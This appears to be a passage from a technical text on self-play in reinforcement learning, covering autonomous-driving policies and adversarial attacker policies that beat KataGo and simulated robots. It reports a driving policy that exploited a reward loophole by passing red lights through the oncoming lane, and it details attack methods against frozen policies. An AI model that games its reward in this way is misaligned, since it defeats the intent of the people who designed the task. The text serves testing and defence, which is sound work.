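Developers can also look for tactics before training finds them. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts self-play, which aims for the most robust solution, with diversity search, which tries to collect all the ways to beat a given opponent. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) uses large pretrained models to explore new strategies in multi-agent games, and one variant looks for policies that are both strong and different from each other. Running such a search against a frozen checkpoint could give developers a list of tactics to sort in advance. The list would include simulator exploits as well as sound tactics, and would cover only tactics that work against that checkpoint.

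Developers can also log events that no real machine could produce, such as solid objects overlapping, objects appearing outside the walls, a body gaining more energy than its motors supplied, or a driving force acting on a body that isn't touching the ground. Logging the last of these would have flagged box surfing even if nobody had imagined it. If any of these events suddenly becomes more frequent, the developer should save the checkpoint and watch the recordings before the other side starts learning a defence.

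## When the other agents are people: self-play for driving

A racing drone that depends on its training partner's habits loses races against unfamiliar opponents. A self-driving car constantly meets unfamiliar drivers, most of them people who also want to avoid a crash, so it has to fit in with the way people drive rather than beat them. Self-play can fail to teach this, and the failure is hard to notice because copies of a policy may drive together perfectly by rules that no person follows.

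### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment, one coming from the other's left. Each driver either goes or yields. Crossing first earns 10 points, and crossing second earns 8 because of the short wait. If both yield, they sit there and earn nothing. If both go, they collide and lose 100 points each. In this table, the left car's score comes first:

| | Right car goes | Right car yields |
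|---|---|---|
| Left car goes | −100, −100 | 10, 8 |
| Left car yields | 8, 10 | 0, 0 |

"Left yields" is a Nash equilibrium because the left car would score 108 points less if it also went, and the right car would score 10 less if it also yielded. "Right yields" is an equilibrium for the same reasons. The game is general-sum, since the two scores can add up to 18, 0 or −200. A driver who is in the left car half the time averages 9 points per meeting under either convention, so self-play does not favor either one. Chance events early in training may determine which one the copies adopt.

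Suppose a policy has learned "right yields" and meets people who follow "left yields". When the policy drives the left car, both cars go and collide. When it drives the right car, both wait. Its average score is −50. Tests against copies of itself would never reveal the problem, because the copies always cross safely.

A two-player zero-sum game doesn't have this problem, because any equilibrium policy there guarantees at least the value of the game.

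Adding a few humanlike drivers to the training pool may not be enough. Suppose 20% of the other drivers are humanlike and follow "left yields", the rest are copies that follow "right yields", and the policy can't tell them apart. Following "right yields" averages 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 50 = −2.8 points, while following "left yields" averages 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 50 = −38.2. Switching to "left yields" improves the policy's average only if more than half of the drivers it meets follow that convention.

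Real drivers can watch each other for a few seconds and brake, rather than choosing blindly. A policy can learn to rely on what the other car is doing instead of on a convention, but only if some drivers in training break the convention. Suppose the other car ought to yield but goes anyway with probability ε. Going then earns 10(1 − ε) − 100ε on average, and yielding earns 8ε. Going is better only if ε is below 10/118, or about 8.5%, so if more drivers than that break the convention, a car with priority shouldn't cross without checking.

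### Gigaflow

The strongest evidence that self-play can teach driving comes from Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, without any recordings of human driving. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs and cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

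Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Every world uses one of eight maps, which the simulator randomly stretches, skews and mirrors. Road users start in random places and must reach random destinations. One network with about six million weights controls them all, from heavy lorries to pedestrians, and learns with PPO. Most driving is uneventful and the critic predicts its outcome well, so the system discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the steps that went clearly better or worse than predicted.

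Each road user's reward is a weighted sum of separate terms. In simplified form:

reward = c₁ × (progress to goals) − c₂ × (collisions) + c₃ × (lane keeping) − c₄ × (traffic violations) − c₅ × (harsh movements)

In *reward conditioning*, the simulator draws random reward weights for each road user and gives them to the policy as inputs. Suppose that waiting at a red light reduces a driver's total reward by 0.3 points because later rewards are delayed, and that the penalty for running the light is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Drivers whose penalty is below 0.3 will learn to run the light, so about 30% of the cars in training will do so. A policy can't observe the other drivers' weights or destinations, and it has to cope with careful drivers, drivers who ignore red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. After training, a developer can choose a cautious driving style by setting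 the reward weights, without retraining the network.

Some skills took a great deal of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 10⁸ steps of experience, summed over all road users, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 × 10⁹ steps they could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 10¹¹ steps, all of them merged reliably. The full training run had over 10¹² steps.

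Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three established benchmarks, and it beat the best specialised system on each. CARLA is a simulator with hand-designed incidents, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic:

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Collisions | Collisions the researchers blame on their policy |
|---|---|---|---|
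| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 0 |
| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | 5 |

In many of the other cases, the car started in a collision, or another road user drove or walked into it. The researchers made these judgements themselves but published videos of the failures.

The researchers describe these tests as driving amid human drivers, but no person in them could respond to the policy. A formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other cars, which in Waymax followed the recorded drivers' paths. If v is a car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap it wants to keep, then IDM sets:

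acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, and δ controls how soon acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. The formula adjusts a car's speed to the car in front but doesn't model negotiation at a crossing. Still, Gigaflow's policy had never trained with IDM traffic, so its low collision rate is good evidence that it didn't rely on other cars driving the way its copies do.

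The best-known result, from Gigaflow, is weaker evidence. Its policy drove over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found a crash as often as every 24,800 kilometres. But all the other road users in the test were copies of the policy, with their weights set to prioritise safety. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often. The result shows that traffic made up of these copies is very safe, as it would be at the crossing whichever convention they had adopted. We can't infer from it how often one copy would crash among people.

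### Good against copies, worse against others

BehaviorBench, introduced in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), tests this directly by changing the traffic around a policy. Its 1,000 difficult scenes come from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving company, and include merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. The researchers trained policies by self-play in PufferDrive, a fast open-source simulator, and saved checkpoints up to 10¹¹ steps. In traffic controlled by policies from the same kind of self-play, the policy with a simple reward caused almost no collisions at any checkpoint. In IDM traffic, its collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't improve steadily with more training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

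This is strong evidence that more self-play won't necessarily make a policy compatible with other drivers. It doesn't show what another tenfold increase in training would do, and Gigaflow trained for more than 10¹² steps. Part of the gap may also come from how the other cars drive. A self-play car can swerve to avoid a collision, while an IDM car mostly reacts to the car ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues counted only collisions that their policy caused, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

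Their overall scores help to separate the two explanations. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and for keeping to its lane. The rule-based planner in this table, PDM, has never trained with any traffic, so changes in its score must come from the traffic:

| Other traffic | Rule-based planner | Self-play policy | Hybrid of the two |
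|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| IDM | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| SMART, a model that imitates people | 30.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Recorded drivers, who can't react | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |

When IDM traffic replaces self-play traffic, the self-play policy loses 22% of its score and the rule-based planner loses 17%, so most of the policy's drop could mean that IDM traffic is harder to drive in. The comparison with SMART traffic is more informative because the rule-based planner does slightly better there than among self-play cars, while the self-play policy does 19% worse. The self-play policy seems to have adapted to copies of itself in ways that don't suit humanlike drivers.

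Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning with making Gigaflow robust, but their own experiments don't isolate its effect. They also note that the method needed a very long training run and that the developer still has to choose the range of weights. They showed that one conditioned network can produce different driving styles. Among IDM cars, its aggressive setting crashed most often. The cautious setting crashed slightly more than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic creates new conflicts. A developer therefore can't make such a car safe just by choosing the most cautious setting.

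The proposed remedy is the hybrid planner in the last column. Its rule-based part predicts that the other cars will keep their current speed and direction for four seconds. It generates 15 plans with different target speeds and rejects any that would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The car follows these rules in routine traffic, but if none of the plans passes, the self-play policy takes over. The planner then simulates several of the policy's preferred actions for one second and picks the best. The hybrid had the best score in nearly every test, including 92.5 on nuPlan, where the self-play policy alone scored 67.2.

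However, the rule-based planner scored 92.1 on the nuPlan test on its own, although it can't change lanes. The test uses the same standard set of 1,118 scenes as the Gigaflow study. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can do well on this set by following its lane and checking for collisions, so Gigaflow's result on it is weak evidence of skill in dealing with other drivers. BehaviorBench is also limited, since it doesn't yet model traffic lights or stop signs.

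### An attempt to repeat Gigaflow

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for a car that they eventually want to run in the city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, and used random reward weights as Gigaflow did. They compared two network designs, called Deep Sets and Transformer. On three sets of CARLA routes, both scored far below Gigaflow. The score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions:

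| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The comparison can't show which part of the method failed, because the Tartu and Gigaflow policies differed in many ways. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer was trained on 57 years of driving and Deep Sets on 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had never driven on them. The study is more useful for its close inspection of individual failures, most of which involved the Transformer.

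Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 cases in which CARLA recorded that the Transformer had run a red light. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red, but CARLA also penalises one that has passed the line without fully entering the junction. These violations came from the difference between the two definitions, not from self-play or the policy's attitude to risk, and a developer could remove them by training with the definition that applies on the road.

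In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the policy avoided the penalty by driving around the line. The penalised line covered only the lane that enters the junction, so the car passed the light in the oncoming lane. Exploiting this loophole in the reward is much more dangerous than crossing late. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. They can't explain why Gigaflow had so few red-light violations, since its reward seems to have been very similar.

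The stop-sign results also reflect the reward. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in the city. The researchers therefore treated every such line as a yield line and didn't penalise cars for crossing one. When they watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, they found:

| What the policy did | Share |
|---|---|
| Drove on when there was nobody it needed to yield to | 62% |
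| Stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| Failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

In the first group, the policy broke the law but followed the reward the researchers had chosen. The last group, about 16 cases, is more worrying because the researchers wanted the policy to learn to yield.

The researchers then tested yielding in 63 scenes that resemble the two-car game. Both cars used the Transformer policy. One was on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if neither had changed speed. No cars crashed, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road yielded to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene, so the way the two cars settled who goes first barely depended on them.

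A person on the main road would normally expect the other car to wait. The policy might brake in time if the person didn't slow down, but the experiment had no such driver. The policy had no collisions in the experiment, so a developer who counted only collisions would have missed this risk.

The policy's behavior around pedestrians could also depend on the simulator. Sisask and colleagues placed a person beside a zebra crossing in 64 scenes, and the policy stopped to let them cross in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. In training, pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted to a car. Passing behind somebody is safe if they keep walking, but a real person may stop or step back when a car approaches.

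The policy did learn some ordinary driving habits. In 128 scenes that required a lane change before a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. The random weights also changed behaviour as intended. Drivers whose collision penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range took part in 49% of crashes, compared with about 19% if every pair of cars had been equally likely to crash. Careful drivers therefore met many careless ones in training, yet the copies still didn't learn who has priority. Varied rewards can teach a policy to anticipate unexpected behaviour, but they don't favour the human convention for who goes first.

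### Anchoring the policy to human driving

A more direct remedy is to reward the policy for driving as people do. In *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), the policy trains by self-play while a second network, which has learned from recordings of human drivers, acts as a reference. At every step, the reference gives a probability for each of 200 short movements that a car could make next. The training objective subtracts a penalty for differing from it:

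objective = PPO objective − β × D

D = sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

Here π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a, π_ref(a) is the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and becomes large if the policy often does things that people rarely do.

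The crossing shows how this could select a convention. Suppose people in the left car yield 95% of the time and people in the right car go 95% of the time. A policy that always follows this convention has a divergence of ln(1/0.95), or 0.05, while one that always does the opposite has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. Before the copies settle on either convention, even a small β favours the human one. Once they have settled on the opposite convention, a driver who switches alone loses 59 points per meeting and reduces the divergence by only 2.94. The reduction in the penalty would outweigh that loss only if β were above 20. Applying the anchor from the start is therefore probably better than adding it to a finished policy.

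Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 recorded scenes and measured the results with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. This test scores how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in its speeds, distances and use of the road. A perfect match would score somewhat below 1, because the test compares probabilities:

| Training method | Realism of cars | Realism of pedestrians and cyclists |
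|---|---|---|
| Self-play with PPO | 0.710 | 0.648 |
| Self-play with a simpler human anchor (HR-PPO) | 0.716 | 0.668 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.729 |

CAT-K, the imitation model used as the reference, scored 0.766 for cars. SPACeR's policy came close to that score at about a fiftieth of the size, ran roughly ten times as many scenes per second, and crashed less often. The penalty on divergence produced most of the improvement. Adding a reward for individual actions that people often choose made little difference, probably because people drive in many different ways.

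The reference didn't have to be very good. The policy reached 0.732 even with a small reference that scored only 0.636. Self-play lets the policy correct some of the reference's mistakes because the policy trains on the consequences of its own actions.

However, a higher realism score on this test doesn't always mean safer driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car went straight on. It stayed on the road but got a low score for its use of the map. If a recording contains a false collision caused by sensor noise, a policy can score better by repeating it. Chang and colleagues also didn't test who yields at crossings, so it isn't known whether the anchor corrects the kind of priority mistake seen in Tartu.

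Another way to use human data is to mix a small amount into self-play, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general formula for deciding whether a car has yielded, so they think this method could teach yielding at stop lines. It requires recordings of human driving from a place with the same conventions.

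### Separate kinds of road user

Gigaflow simulates pedestrians with the same equations of motion as cars but different settings, so a car that trains with them may learn to expect movements that people on foot don't make. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists different ways of moving, different rewards and partly separate networks. Pedestrians, for example, can stop instantly. They get no reward for following a lane, and they lose a little for entering the road. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. All three learn together by self-play, without human recordings.

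On the 2023 version of the realism test, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. When the researchers gave all road users the same motion and rewards, SHRED's score fell to 0.604. On the 2024 version, they tested the two changes separately:

| Motion | Rewards | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 0.721 |
| Shared | Separate | 0.718 |
| Separate | Shared | 0.714 |
| Shared | Shared | 0.686 |

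Either kind of separation gives most of the benefit. Cars lost the most realism when everything was shared, but the shared version made them move like pedestrians, which would make almost any car less realistic.

The driving test is more relevant to safety. Chang and colleagues used the policy to drive one car through interPlan, a set of difficult scenes with jaywalkers, roadworks and accident sites. It scored 67.5 on the official set of 80 scenes. A policy that had trained only with other self-play cars and scripted pedestrians scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. Training with pedestrians and cyclists that learn therefore seems to work better than training with scripted ones, mainly for scenes with many pedestrians and cyclists. The hybrid planner from BehaviorBench scored 43.2 on the official set.

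SHRED doesn't solve the problem of conventions. Chang and colleagues warn that right-of-way rules may not emerge if neither the simulator nor the reward includes them. A driving policy won't learn who has priority at a junction from more realistic walking. It could learn this if it were anchored to human data, and the researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

### Driving from camera images

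All these policies receive exact lists of nearby road users and their positions. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, and it can't observe a child behind a parked van. Gigapixel, a simulator from Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, produces simple camera images in which cars and people are boxes and lanes are flat strips. Training a large image-based network directly by reinforcement learning would take too long, so they divided the work into three stages:

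1. A small *teacher* policy learns by self-play from exact positions, with random reward weights as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger *student* network drives all the cars in the simulator from images. In each situation it reaches, the teacher shows what it would do next, and the student learns to copy that.
3. The part of the student that interprets images learns from pairs of real photographs and matching simulated images. The part that plans the route stays fixed.

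In the second stage, the student practises recovering from its own mistakes, which it couldn't do by copying recordings of good driving. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score. That figure excludes the teacher's own training, which took 25 billion steps.

Rowe and colleagues tested their self-play policy in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets as realistic images and lets the car move through them. The policy averaged 38.5 points, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. The gain was larger with a simpler network, from 20.7 to 33.2. But in the most difficult scenes, which had aggressive traffic, the self-play policy scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the imitation policy. The imitation policy tended to drive fast enough to escape the aggressive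 cars, while the self-play policy yielded to them and often got stuck. Across all scenes, the self-play policy crashed at an average speed of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation policy.

In a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, the self-play policy scored 50.1 and the imitator 48.3, but an imitator also trained on simulated examples of recovery reached 54.7. Camera-based self-play is therefore competitive with imitation, but not clearly better. The simulator also limits the policy, because its world is made of boxes and has no rain, glare or debris. During training, the teacher may react to a car that the student can't see. Pedestrians and cyclists in Gigapixel replay recorded movements, so the policy can't learn how they would respond to it.

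### Has any of these policies driven on a public road?

None of these studies reports a test on a public road. This is the closest that each system came:

| System | Closest test to real driving |
|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Recorded scenes with sensor errors, and rule-based traffic |
| BehaviorBench policies | Recorded scenes, with several kinds of simulated traffic |
| Tartu policies | A detailed map of the city where the researchers hope to use them |
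| SPACeR | Comparison with recorded human traffic |
| SHRED | Comparison with recorded human traffic, and simulated driving in difficult scenes |
| Gigapixel | Real photographs and realistic reconstructions of streets |

Rowe and colleagues write that earlier self-play methods have shown promising transfer to "real-world driving", but in this field "real-world" often refers to recordings of real traffic replayed in a simulator. Companies may have tested self-play policies on roads without publishing the results. Apple, Bosch, Applied Intuition and Torc Robotics employ researchers who worked on these projects.

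Sisask and colleagues plan to drive in Tartu but consider their current policies unfit for it. The cars crash and leave the road too often, and follow traffic rules inconsistently. The policies also rely on perfect knowledge of every nearby object, so the researchers want to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training.

The published driving tests also lack a person who can respond to the policy. Recorded drivers keep moving whatever the car does, and simulated ones respond only as their formula or network allows. The few drone races against a champion did have a human opponent who could respond. Developers could have volunteers meet the policy at a junction in a driving simulator and record who yields as well as who crashes. That would expose a mismatch between the policy's conventions and people's before the car reached a real crossing, without putting anyone at risk.

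## Testing the policy against opponents built to beat it

Volunteers at a simulated junction would reveal the mistakes that ordinary driving provokes, but other weaknesses appear only when an opponent behaves in ways ordinary opponents would not. To look for these, a developer can freeze the finished policy, called the *victim*, and train an *attacker* solely to beat it. Researchers have defeated strong self-play policies this way, often with a small fraction of the training the victim received.

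### The test procedure

The developer first freezes the policy's weights and anything else that affects its behaviour, such as a runtime safety filter. The tests then run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Frozen past versions.** The checkpoints already exist, so these games cost only simulator time. A loss to an old version shows that the policy has forgotten something.
2. **Independently trained policies.** These come from runs with other random seeds and, if possible, other training methods. They reveal a policy that depends on familiar partners.
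3. **Scripted and human opponents.** The scripts should include bad play as well as good. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones that had learned to chase and evade each other sometimes crashed when the opponent flew erratically or just hovered. People need repeated attempts and permission to look for weaknesses, because they can adapt between games.
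4. **A new attacker.** The developer trains it from scratch against the frozen policy, and rewards it only for making that policy lose.

A driving policy also needs traffic that doesn't consist of its own copies, as in BehaviorBench.

Since the victim no longer changes, PPO can train an attacker without access to the victim's weights, as long as the attacker can play many games against it. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, started their attackers on early versions of the victim and moved to stronger ones as the attackers' win rate rose. A developer can also give the attacker more information than a real opponent would have. In *Keep on Going* (2025), an attacker that looks for weaknesses in a humanoid's walking receives everything the robot observes, plus simulator data the robot never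 gets.

A single attacker may get stuck on a poor tactic, so the developer should train several, from different random seeds and starting points. If the developer then repairs the policy, they have to train new attackers and test it again, because the old ones can only show that the repair works against them.

### What the attacker's score proves

Nobody can find the best response to a policy in a large game, but it does at least as well as any attacker that the developer has trained. In a two-player zero-sum game, therefore:

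exploitability of π ≥ v − J(π, attacker)

Here v is the value of the game and J(π, attacker) is the victim's average score against the attacker. In a game with equal roles, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1, v is 0. If an attacker wins 90% of games and loses 10%, the victim averages −0.8, and its exploitability is at least 0.8. If the attacker wins only 30% and loses the rest, the victim averages +0.4 and the formula gives a lower bound of −0.4, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be negative.

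A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was poor, for example because it trained too briefly or lacked a necessary action. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes tests by Shi and colleagues on controllers for four-legged robots. Small disturbances applied together to the commands, observations and body made the robots fail in cases where a single kind of disturbance had not.

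The score should also come from new games. If a developer trains ten attackers, tests each in 50 games and picks the one that did best, its score in those games was probably partly due to luck.

### Simulated robots beaten by odd postures

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat the simulated wrestlers and footballers of Bansal and colleagues. These victims had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victim's total, in about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers trained five attackers per victim and tested the best one in 1,000 games.

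In the clearest case, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The attacker played the blocker and never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't observe it |
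|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner makes it do worse against a normal blocker but almost immune to the attacker. The attack must therefore work through what the runner observes, since a physical obstacle would still be in the way. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the attack's success. The attacker had found particular postures that disrupt the runner's network.

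In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the attacker couldn't lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games as it tried to tackle the kneeling attacker, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly against four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what the victim observes. A humanoid opponent's joint positions supply 24 numbers, compared with 15 for an ant's. But ants are also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

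Retraining gave only limited protection. After the runner trained against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its skill against a normal blocker. One that trained against both did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before retraining. New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining had at least forced them to make contact.

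### KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy, so their weakness might have come from poor training. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

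The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then prohibited early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Another attacker, trained against this repaired version with about 14% of KataGo's training budget, found a different strategy. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the original program at 4,096 visits it won 97.3%, which puts KataGo's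 exploitability at that setting at about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

Both attackers lose to amateurs, even though they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors therefore persist at a level of skill where Czarnecki and colleagues expected few of them. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from its game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

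### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 visits per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence over a longer period and tried two more. In one, a program and an attacker took turns to train for nine rounds, with 18% of the program's games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then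 trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Victim's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 visits |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 81% | 512 visits |
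| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. The other attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one still lost to the next.

These results also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute, stalled at a 4% win rate when the victim had 4,096 visits. The last attacker in the series, trained with 26% of the victim's compute, won 42% of games against the same network with 16 times as much search. A tester who tried only the separate attacker might have called the program safe at 4,096 visits. Some attackers in the middle of the series also did badly.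 Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the attackers getting stuck, because the last attacker also beat the victims those attackers had struggled against.

Each program did learn to beat the attackers it had met, and across the nine rounds the attackers needed 18 times as much computing as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. Because the transformer fails in the same way, they suspect the cause is self-play itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot never tests for it. They didn't test Go programs trained with a league or PSRO, so it remains open whether more varied opponents would have removed the blind spot.

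### How one rating hides a losing match

A developer who summarised such results in a single Elo rating could miss the attack altogether. The Elo system converts a rating lead of d points into a predicted probability of winning:

probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose A is the policy under test, B is an ordinary opponent and C is an attacker. A beats B in 95% of games, B beats C in 95%, and C beats A in 80%. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are +35 for A, 0 for B and −35 for C. Now suppose the pool contains nine near-identical copies of B, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one training run:

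| Match | Actual win rate of the first | Elo prediction with one B | Elo prediction with nine Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 95% | 55% | 86% |
| B against C | 95% | 55% | 86% |
| A against C | 20% | 60% | 98% |

A has the highest rating in both pools, although it loses to C four times out of five. With nine copies of B, A's lead over C grows from 70 points to about 640. The ratings are fitted to each policy's total results, so heavy losses to one opponent count less as more ordinary opponents are added. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), policies that perform similarly can distort the ratings in the same way, even if they aren't identical.

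In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as games where players have observed cycles.

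Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which scores each policy against an equilibrium mixture of the pool. Extra copies of B then don't change the scores, which are 0 for A, B and C. This is fairer than Elo, but a score of 0 doesn't show that C beats A in 80% of games. The simplest remedy is to publish the whole table of results and highlight the worst result.

### Attacks on control policies since 2025

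Recent work has extended such attacks to machines, though often through sensors instead of an opponent's body. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested a wheeled robot that steers from a camera image. Small, calculated changes to the policy's input drove the robot off the track in all 9 test segments, while random changes of the same size did so in none of 9. This attack used the internals of the policy's network, but a version that didn't need them still succeeded in 17 of 19 segments. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker, as Gleave and colleagues had found with blockers that moved at random.

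Training a policy against more varied opponents doesn't guarantee that it will withstand attackers trained to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that trained PPO attackers against frozen policies in a two-player game. The attackers succeeded 94% of the time against league-trained policies, whichever side they played. Against two policies that had simply been trained together, they succeeded 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other. The league made no clear difference, but the experiment used only three random seeds, and other leagues may do better.

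Defensive training can also go wrong. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a controller steered turbines to disturb each other's wind less. It did very well with accurate sensors, but four of the trained attackers cut the farm's output almost to what it would be without steering. When the controller and an attacker trained together by self-play, the attacker came to dominate, so self-play produced the strongest attackers in the study. Such attackers are useful for testing even when the defender that trained with them isn't good enough to use. Under another training scheme, the controller eventually lost the ability to work with accurate sensors.

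*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks made through third parties that share the victims' environment but are not their opponents. On one map, the researchers retrained the victims against three such agents. The retraining never converged, and it worsened the victims' performance when nobody was attacking. A delivery robot passes many strangers in a day, so tests with a single opponent cover only some of the attacks it could face.

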